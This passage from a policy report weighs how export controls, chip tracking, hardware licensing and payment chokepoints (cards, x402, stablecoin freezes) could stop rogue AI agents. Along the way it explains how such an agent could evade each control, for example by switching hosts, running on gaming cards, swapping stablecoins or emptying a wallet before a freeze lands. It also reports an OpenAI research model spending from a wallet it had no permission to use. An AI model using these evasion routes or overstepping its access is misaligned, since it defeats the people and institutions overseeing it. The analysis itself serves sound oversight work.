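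Companies that host these large models can charge far less because many customers share the same machines. An agent that wants a cheap large model must therefore use a hosting company, which could examine its requests. This restores some of the chokepoint, but many companies in several countries can host the same model, so a refusal by one may delay the agent by only a few minutes.

Ansari also cites Gomes, who argues that restricting open-weight models without governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. If a cloud company closes an agent's account, the agent loses the machine but still has the model, so it can restart wherever someone will rent it another machine.

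## Chip supply as a chokepoint

Every machine an agent rents contains chips that somebody had to buy, and far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips than can rent them out.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with over 60% of the world's AI computing power; also Google, Amazon and AMD | United States |
| Manufacture | TSMC, with over 90% of advanced chips | Taiwan |
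| Packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns | ASML alone | Netherlands |

The Nvidia share is an Epoch AI estimate from early 2026. The TSMC share is a 2023 figure from *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, but the share has probably not changed much since. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that TSMC still made almost all advanced processors and that no other company could package them at a comparable scale.

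Foreign companies dominate every stage of chipmaking except design, and Washington can't simply order them to stop selling. But TSMC's factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, chip designers use American software, and ASML's best machines use a light source it makes in San Diego.

### The foreign direct product rule

The United States turns this dependence into legal authority through the foreign direct product rule. Goods made abroad need an American export licence if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Most versions of the rule cover only certain buyers or destinations, but the version for advanced AI chips covers destinations worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that the US government kept that scope when it rewrote its chip controls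 in November 2026.

In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. TSMC had earned about 14% of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, but it stopped supplying the company in September 2020. In the earlier inequality, TSMC's profit from Huawei (π) was large, but its access to American machines (A) was worth far more. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, though partly because it had sold one of its phone businesses. The American hard drive maker Seagate kept selling foreign-made drives to Huawei, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

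The rule resembles the American claim over dollar payments, but the connection to the United States arises at a different point.

| Step | Dollar clearing | Foreign direct product rule |
|---|---|---|
| What connects the deal to the United States | An American bank moves the money | American technology helped make the chip |
| When the connection arises | At each payment | Once, in the factory |
| Who can stop the deal | The American bank, while the payment is under way | The manufacturer or seller, before delivery |
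| How to avoid the connection | Pay in another currency | Buy a chip made without American technology |
| What the enforcer can do afterwards | Block the next payment | Refuse replacements, repairs and updates |

Suppose a trader in Singapore sells a server with Nvidia chips to a Malaysian company, which sends it on to Shenzhen. The companies could avoid dollar clearing by paying in dirhams, as Adani did for one of its Iranian cargoes, but they can't remove the American technology from the chips. The US claim to jurisdiction over the chips is therefore harder to escape than its claim over payments. It is also harder to enforce, because an American bank can stop a dollar payment, but no American company ships the server out of Malaysia.

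The claim also depends on allied governments tolerating it. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. France and Britain ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington lifted the restrictions within five months. The allies have cooperated more over chips. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

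### What the United States allowed and banned

Washington loosened the controls in 2025 and tightened them in late 2026. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some AI models' parameters. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it, including the control on parameters, in November 2026.

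The US government also began letting Nvidia sell better chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20, a chip designed to stay just within the earlier limits, in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December it approved the much more powerful H200 for 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the H200s travelled from Taiwan through the United States on their way to China, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The article points out that the revenue share gave the government a financial stake in sales it was supposed to restrict.

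The rule of 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and it exempts sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Suppliers seem to have reacted much as banks do when they stop serving a whole country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects.

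Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by early December, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. None was law as of 4 December.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
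- The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone where they should.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

The deadline in the MATCH Act is a threat to allies, like the deadlines the Treasury set for foreign governments over Iranian banks. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist.

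### Smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Vendors had long been selling restricted H100s openly at a market in Shenzhen, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

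The best-known estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes it in support of the Chip Security Act. The figure matches the middle estimate of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, whose full range ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, so the true number could be much smaller or larger.

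The trade has probably grown since. Chinese customs figures show 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap is weak evidence on its own, because Taiwan records the first country a shipment goes to and China records where the goods were made. A server sent through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures, and many ordinary servers travel that way legally. Prices are stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues found that servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones.

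SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of data, puts the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server held eight. It also says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China over the years, an estimate based partly on private sources.

Criminal cases give a lower limit on the scale of chip smuggling to China. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers there, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). Officials may also have failed to pursue some cases properly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were asking whether the government had mishandled an investigation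 in Singapore involving Nvidia's chips.

A chip seller may learn little from an invoice about where its chips will end up. In Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore made up 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. Companies often handle their invoices centrally, so this gap isn't evidence of smuggling.

Manufacturers can be deceived too. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies after TSMC had stopped supplying it. US rules now require manufacturers to presume that any sufficiently advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule narrowed the ways they can do so. TSMC therefore has to investigate the company that designed a chip, much as a bank investigates the owners of a new account.

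### Making chips report their location

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose a location signal, inspections or another method. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires inspections only to be "periodic". An owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could move chips in or out beforehand.

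A location signal works by timing a reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100*t* km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds is within 200 km of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds.

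A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because a busy network also causes delays. A smuggler might extract the secret key and have another machine in Singapore answer in the chip's place. Still, Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies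 outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This suggests that some form of tracking is practical.

A tracked chip reports where it is, but not what it is running. Tracking would help an enforcer notice that a server has moved from Malaysia to China, but it would not help against an agent that someone in another country runs on a server that stays in Malaysia.

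### A chip is sold once

An enforcer can block future chip sales, but chips already delivered keep working without the seller until they break or become too expensive to use. A company with a bank account, by contrast, needs the bank every day, so the enforcer can threaten to cut off its access at any time.

China is a useful example because Epoch AI counts its chips separately. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to owners in China. Suppose all sales to China stopped today and a fixed share *f* of the remaining chips failed each year. Starting with *S*₀ chips, China would have *S*₀(1 − *f*)ᵗ left after *t* years.

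Nobody has published a reliable failure rate for a whole country's chips, but 10% a year is a reasonable guess. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days in 2024, faulty chips or faults in their memory interrupted training 220 times. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year, though engineers could presumably repair some of them. The table also gives results for 5% and 20%. Its last row assumes a 10% failure rate and adds 140,000 smuggled chips each year, the estimate for 2024.

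| Assumption | Chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fail each year | 1,064,000 | 960,000 | 867,000 |
| 10% fail each year | 1,008,000 | 816,000 | 661,000 |
| 20% fail each year | 896,000 | 573,000 | 367,000 |
| 10% fail, 140,000 smuggled in | 1,148,000 | 1,196,000 | 1,235,000 |

If 10% of the chips failed each year and no more were smuggled in, 59% would still work after five years. If smuggling continued at the 2024 rate, the stock would grow. The starting figure may also be too low. Nanos and colleagues claim that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips are in China, which would be equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, since an H100 with its supporting equipment draws about a kilowatt.

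The agent in the middle budget above needs one A100. If it ran on one chip from this stock, it would use one of about 1.12 million today, or one of about 661,000 after five years. Even if only 1% of those remaining chips were available to agents, about 6,600 agents could run at once. Rents would probably rise as chips became scarcer, and some agents could no longer afford to run. But an agent running a fraud that brings in thousands of dollars from each victim could pay much more than $1.50 an hour.

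The same ban would do far more damage to a country trying to train the best models. If the rest of the world doubled its number of chips each year, China's share would fall from 5.5% today to about 0.5% after three years and 0.1% after five. Export controls are therefore better suited to slowing a large competitor than to stopping a small user.

Chipmaking machines need regular servicing and spare parts. An enforcer that stops the servicing can reduce output at factories that already have the machines, much as it can cut off access to an existing bank account. This is why the servicing rules in the MATCH Act matter so much to ASML, and perhaps why negotiators replaced a ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission.

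### Controls built into the chip

Some engineers want chips to need permission to keep working after they are sold. In one design, each chip has a usage allowance that falls as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops unless the owner gets a new licence. The enforcer could then refuse to renew the licence, much as it can have a bank account closed.

Security blocks built into a chip would take up little space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 of them per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Many blocks are harder to disable than one, but they are spread across the chip with no single protective case around them. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case and routes all of the AI chip's inputs and outputs through it, which may slow the chip down. The cheapest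 option would adapt the counters that H100s already use to measure their own activity, but these were built for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's basic software.

Ansari's review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. Cloud billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use are deployable now. Counting computations on the chip itself still needs research and is among the least mature mechanisms, along with cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model and enforcement built into hardware. An international agreement would need these three most.

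Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Many chips sold before then would still be in use without the controls.

Buyers may also refuse chips that a foreign government can switch off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied installing any. A real usage allowance would justify their suspicion and give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. To stop an agent this way, the enforcer would also first have to find out which chip the agent was using.

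### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* examines how well controls on computing power would work as dangerous AI systems came to need fewer chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, governments would have to bring all new chips into monitored facilities, find existing chips outside those facilities, and prevent "escape" from the control regime. The paper uses "escape" to mean a monitored facility breaking the rules, not an AI model getting out.

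They conclude that preventing escape remains feasible even when a violation takes very few chips. Inspectors would already know where each chip was, and they could cut the facility's power if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Tracking new chips is also fairly manageable because few factories can make them.

Hidden chips are much harder to find in smaller facilities. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

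Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, an owner who tries to hide a facility may be able to conceal one above that limit. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, investigators should be able to trace most of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for.

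The finding about escape is less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that governments have already gathered all the chips into facilities with inspectors. No such system exists, and the paper doesn't address whether companies and countries would accept one. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so an enforcer looking for such an agent would have to search people's homes.

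### Rare earths and Chinese chips

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and chipmaking machines. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop production.

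In October 2025 China announced its own version of the US foreign direct product rule. Goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if manufacturers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. Beijing said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The April licensing requirement stayed in place.

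The Chinese suspension ran until 10 November 2026, nine days before the new American chip rule took effect. It is unclear whether Beijing has extended it. In July, China denounced the three American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In mid-November, Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, still treated Chinese retaliation for the new rule as an open question. China's rare-earth threat has already won one American concession, so Washington has to consider that threat whenever it tightens the chip controls.

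China is also replacing American chips with its own. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the controls may be helping Huawei and its rival Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. This is an investor's view rather than a measurement, and figures for Chinese output vary widely. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Even the lower figure is more than the 112,000 chips that China would lose in the first year at a 10% failure rate.

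Chinese chips are still weaker than Nvidia's, and China has trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* explains that without ASML's best machines, China should in principle be unable to make the most advanced generations of chips. But a small agent doesn't need those generations. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, with a 7-nanometre process, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, already produces chips of roughly that generation. SMIC's factories contain American machines, so the foreign direct product rule may well cover many of those chips, but Washington has no practical way to stop one Chinese company from selling them to another.

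## Payment systems as chokepoints over AI agents

An AI agent has to pay for the chips it rents, whoever made them. Cutting off payments worked against the businesses behind the email spam of around 2010, which were small sellers that moved easily between hosts and countries. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect, because those sellers were people and needed card payments from ordinary shoppers, but researchers measured the effects of the payment cutoffs unusually well.

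### What spam sellers couldn't replace

In October 2010 a spam email for Viagra led to a website on a server in Brazil, with a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the card payment, and the package came from Chennai. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) tried to find out which part of such a business would be hardest to replace. They gathered almost a billion links from three months of spam, grouped the websites by the business behind them, and placed over 100 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. The company that issued the cards could tell them which bank had received the money.

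They got this information for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software. (The 95% is weighted by the amount of spam, because the researchers couldn't see total sales.)

Web address registration was fairly concentrated too, with one Russian company handling almost 40% of it. But a spammer could buy a new address for under a dollar and rent a new host from about $30 a month, while an account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

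Card networks and brand owners then began acting against these accounts. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit of its own product, identify the bank that took the payment and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 drug and software sellers over two years and completed 429 orders. They looked at what happened to a seller's next order after one of its accounts went out of use.

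| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually led sellers to switch banks. Switching could be expensive, since the old bank might keep more than $1 million it had held back to cover refunds and fines. But sellers were only slightly more likely to stop taking orders after a complaint than without one.

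The exception was software, where orders stopped in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. These numbers are small, and the brand owners chose whom to complain about, but sellers' messages support the finding. One large software company had pursued every seller and every replacement account, and a forum user wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed." (OEM was the trade's name for this counterfeit software.) Two sellers survived by dropping the complaining company's products.

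Some drug sellers also adapted by having banks record their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Others asked new customers for identification to keep out undercover buyers, and one marketer said that only about 10% of orders were going through at the time. Some tried PayPal or Bitcoin but failed because most shoppers wanted to pay by card. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, later found that cutting off payments could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

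An AI agent's customers and suppliers may be easier to move away from cards than those shoppers were, especially if they are software themselves.

### How agents pay

Most agents that shop for people spend their owner's money through an ordinary card or bank account. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which a granola bar maker gives her agent $400 to run an advertising campaign. The agent buys the images, music and script as well as the advertisements.

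Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one way to keep an agent within such limits. According to *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), the owner first approves an open "mandate", a digitally signed permission. A second mandate fixes what is in the shopping cart, and the agent signs a third to pay for it. If the granola agent tried to spend $600, the payment should fail. The mandates also expire (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026).

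*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports that AP2 does not change what card networks and banks do. So the bank that issued the card can still decline a payment or cancel the card, whatever the agent has signed.

An agent can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The most widely used system for this is x402, which the American crypto exchange Coinbase launched in 2025. A payment works as follows:

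1. The agent asks a website for something, such as an answer from an AI model.
2. The website replies with a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment from its wallet.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the payment, submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee.
5. The website delivers the answer.

An AI agent can make a purchase without human approval or an account with the seller, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). AI model use is the largest category of purchase, and 87% of payments are for 10 cents or less.

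The two systems are merging. Dautner (2026) reports in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* that American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe have joined the foundation that oversees x402, and Roberts notes that x402 can also carry card payments. PYMNTS expects no single winner among the many rival standards (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). An enforcer would therefore gain little from controlling a standard and would have to work through the firms that hold or move the money.

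| Who can refuse | How | What the agent could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that issued the card | Declines the payment or cancels the card | Use someone else's card |
| Card network | Stops recognising the agent, or fines the seller's bank | Pay in tokens |
| Seller's bank | Closes the seller's account | Buy from another seller |
| Wallet company | Locks the wallet, if it holds the keys | Keep its own keys |
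| Facilitator | Declines to submit the payment | Use another facilitator |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freezes the tokens | Swap them for bitcoin or ether first |
| Seller | Turns the customer away | Buy from another seller |

Facilitators may be a promising chokepoint. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase supports, and 68% on the Solana blockchain. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found that Coinbase was the largest facilitator overall and that only 6.77% of 53,576 sellers' servers used more than one facilitator. If Coinbase refused to process an agent's payment, most sellers couldn't immediately accept it another way.

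But x402 is open source, and Ling and colleagues counted 30 facilitators on Base alone. A seller that wanted the agent's business could add another far more quickly than a spammer could find a new bank. So although facilitators are concentrated, they are easy to replace, as spammers' web addresses were.

### "Know your agent"

Banks have to identify their customers, but those checks don't identify the software using an account. In September 2026 Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, listed what else they would need to know: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" The payments arm of Ant Digital's parent company had just begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a "know your agent" framework, according to *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026). Card networks, digital wallets and online marketplaces would use it to recognise each other's trusted agents.

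Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its messages to a shop with a private key. The shop can look up the matching public key to tell the agent from an unknown bot. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) describes a related idea, an agent wallet that uses a payment credential as proof of identity. In effect, trust in the agent rests on the bank's earlier check on the cardholder.

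These systems could make refusal much more powerful. If thousands of shops accept only agents on a shared list, whoever runs the list can shut an agent out of all of them at once. An enforcer would then need to persuade only a few card networks, which fear regulators and have little to gain from any one agent.

However, the checks mostly protect shops from strangers, so they may miss an agent that uses a real person's credentials. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model paid fees from a crypto wallet it had no permission to use, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The model spent only test tokens of little value, but identifying the wallet's owner would not have revealed that the model was spending them.

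The new framework's members are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. In November 2025 the central bank separately proposed guidelines that would have financial institutions list the AI they use, including agents, and control each system according to its risk. Because the guidelines concern a bank's own AI, they would cover a payment assistant that a Singapore bank offered its customers, but not how the bank should spot a stranger's agent using a customer's account.

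An agent with a crypto wallet can avoid these checks altogether by paying outside the card system. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) therefore expects finance between agents to develop first in crypto markets rather than at regulated institutions.

### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the tokens in a wallet it knows nothing about. The program that controls the token contains a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer from them. The wallet's owner still has the keys but can't move the tokens. Most x402 payments use USDC, which the American company Circle issues, so Circle could freeze most of the money agents use on x402.

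In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and to obey lawful orders to freeze tokens. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Foreign issuers must also be able to obey such orders if they want American platforms to offer their tokens. Those that cannot risk losing access to American crypto customers, much as foreign banks can be threatened with the loss of their dollar accounts.

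An order can name an address instead of a person, which matters when an agent has no known owner. But somebody has to connect the address to the agent first, and the issuer usually can't. Suppose Circle sells $10 million of USDC to an exchange. The exchange sells $500 of it to a programmer, who sends $50 to an agent, which pays a host. Circle has identified only the exchange, so it doesn't know which address belongs to the agent.

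US regulators are deciding how far the duty to identify holders should extend beyond that first buyer. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) reports that they want the rules to cover firms that deal with later holders, such as exchanges. A later holder who returns tokens to the issuer for dollars might also count as the issuer's customer. Neither rule would require anyone to identify an agent that receives tokens from another private wallet and spends them without using an exchange.

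Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, according to AMLBot, a company that sells crypto compliance tools. Circle, another issuer, froze about $109 million at 372 addresses. Circle says it freezes funds only when the law requires it to, whereas Tether also responds to informal police requests.

These averages suggest that issuers mainly freeze large sums, though a few huge wallets could raise the averages even if many frozen wallets were small. An agent that spends $1,400 a month and keeps three months' costs in reserve holds $4,200, less than a hundredth of Tether's average. An investigator with limited time would have little reason to start with such a small wallet.

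Freezes may also be too slow to stop an agent from moving its money. Tether's freezes need approval from several people, whose signatures appear on the public blockchain. In one case that AMLBot described, 44 minutes passed between the request and the freeze. The wallet was on Tron, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions about every three seconds, so the owner had time for hundreds of transfers. An agent could watch for requests that list its address and automatically empty the wallet before the freeze takes effect.

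AMLBot found that owners had moved about $78 million during these gaps since 2017. Tether froze far more than that, so most owners apparently weren't watching. The longer delay usually comes earlier, while victims report a theft and the police trace the money.

### Tornado Cash

Freezing crypto funds requires an issuer who can freeze them, but some crypto services have nobody in charge. Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, is the best test of what an enforcer can do about such a service.

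Tornado Cash hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), along with a scrambled version of a secret. Later the user withdraws 10 ether to a new address by proving they know one of the secrets, without revealing which one. If 500 people have made the same deposit, an observer can't easily tell which of them is withdrawing. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the main program.

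On 8 August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. Intermediaries reacted quickly. Circle froze USDC at the listed addresses, the software site GitHub took down the code, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked access. Deposits fell by about 68% in the next 30 days, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis.

The program itself kept running. Some of the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks left out transactions involving Tornado Cash, but others included them. Researchers found that the average wait for these transactions rose from about 16 seconds to 29. Users with technical skills or a copy of the website were barely affected.

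Use recovered while the sanctions were still in force. Deposits came to roughly $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, about 50% more than in all of 2023, though part of the rise was due to a much higher ether price. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the sanctions had a lasting effect on transaction volume and user diversity, but that the net flow of money into the program recovered. The sanctions seem to have deterred casual users more than determined ones.

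Six Tornado Cash users had sued the Treasury, with Coinbase paying for the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers. IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, lets the government block property, and the court held that a program nobody can own, change or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

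The ruling would not fully protect an ownerless agent. The agent's program might not count as property, but people can own its tokens and the server it rents. OFAC's power to block the tokens is less clear, because IEEPA covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and if nobody controls the agent, its tokens might not meet that condition. A court order to the stablecoin's issuer could avoid that question.

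Prosecutors could still pursue the people who built Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Such cases may discourage others from releasing similar software, but they don't stop a program that is already running.

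### Does an agent ever need ordinary money?

A small agent can buy computing power without turning its tokens into dollars, so an enforcer can't concentrate only on the exchanges and banks that make the conversion. The agent can pay for a hosted model with USDC through x402, without opening an account. To run its own copy of a model, it can rent a GPU on Akash, a marketplace where people rent out computers and customers can pay from a crypto wallet without showing identification. Some ordinary hosting companies accept crypto on similar terms.

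The host, however, usually does need ordinary money, because its electricity company and landlord want dollars or euros. Suppose a host receives $20,000 a month in tokens, including $1,095 from an agent renting an A100, and sells them through an exchange that has checked the host's identity. An enforcer could require the exchange to drop hosts that serve such agents, much as FinCEN's rules make New York banks watch for foreign banks that serve a banned bank.

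If the host keeps 20% of its income as profit, it makes about $2,600 a year from the agent and $48,000 from all its customers. It should drop the agent if keeping it brings more than a 5.5% chance of losing the whole business. A risk that high is realistic in a country that supervises exchanges well. But the host would probably find another exchange, and it may not know which customer is the agent.

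An agent's income can also start as ordinary money. People who hire an agent to write or design something mostly want to pay by card, as the spammers' customers did. Fraud victims often convert their money to crypto themselves. In a typical crypto investment fraud, the victim buys tokens on a legitimate exchange and sends them to the criminal, so the exchange or the victim's bank may be the last firm able to stop the payment. The FBI received reports of about $5.8 billion in losses from this kind of fraud in 2024.

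An agent that both earns and spends tokens avoids all of this, but the economy where it could do so is still small. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base. Ling and colleagues examined a similar number of payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days up to June 2026. They found that 21% were fictitious, such as wallets paying themselves, and another 64% passed between linked wallets. Such payments are cheap to fake because the facilitator pays the fees.

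By their estimate, real independent trade was worth at least about $188,000 and at most $20.3 million. At $1,095 a month per chip, the lower figure would have rented about 19 A100s over the period and the higher about 2,000. By late November agents were paying about $228,500 a week across five blockchains, according to *AI 代理支付週交易額破 22 萬美元 Base 與 Solana 橫掃逾七成市占* (林, 2026). That would rent about 900 A100s if all the payments were real and were spent on renting chips. These figures leave out tokens that customers send directly to hosts, so they understate the computing power for sale.

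On the six conditions, the result depends on what kind of money the agent uses.

| Condition | Cards and bank accounts | Dollar stablecoins | Bitcoin and ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong if ordinary people pay the agent | Strong for x402 purchases | Weak, since few sellers insist on them |
| Lack of substitutes | Weak for an agent that can trade in tokens | Weak, because swapping takes seconds | Weak |
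| Reach over the intermediary | Strong | Strong for issuers that want American customers | Only over exchanges and similar firms |
| Ability to recognise the target | Good for the account holder, poor for the agent | Poor until someone traces the wallet | Poor until someone traces the wallet |
| Incentive to comply | Strong | Strong | Strong for supervised exchanges |
| Speed of effect | Seconds to decline a payment, weeks to close a seller's account | Immediate once frozen, often slow to begin | Only when the money reaches an exchange |

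Card payments work about as well as a chokepoint against AI agents as they did against spammers. They are effective against an agent that depends on money from the public, as long as someone keeps closing its replacement accounts. Freezing stablecoins depends mainly on surprise, because an agent that expects a freeze can first swap its tokens for bitcoin or ether. It would then be exposed to changes in their price and would find fewer sellers on x402.

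### Lawful agents and users

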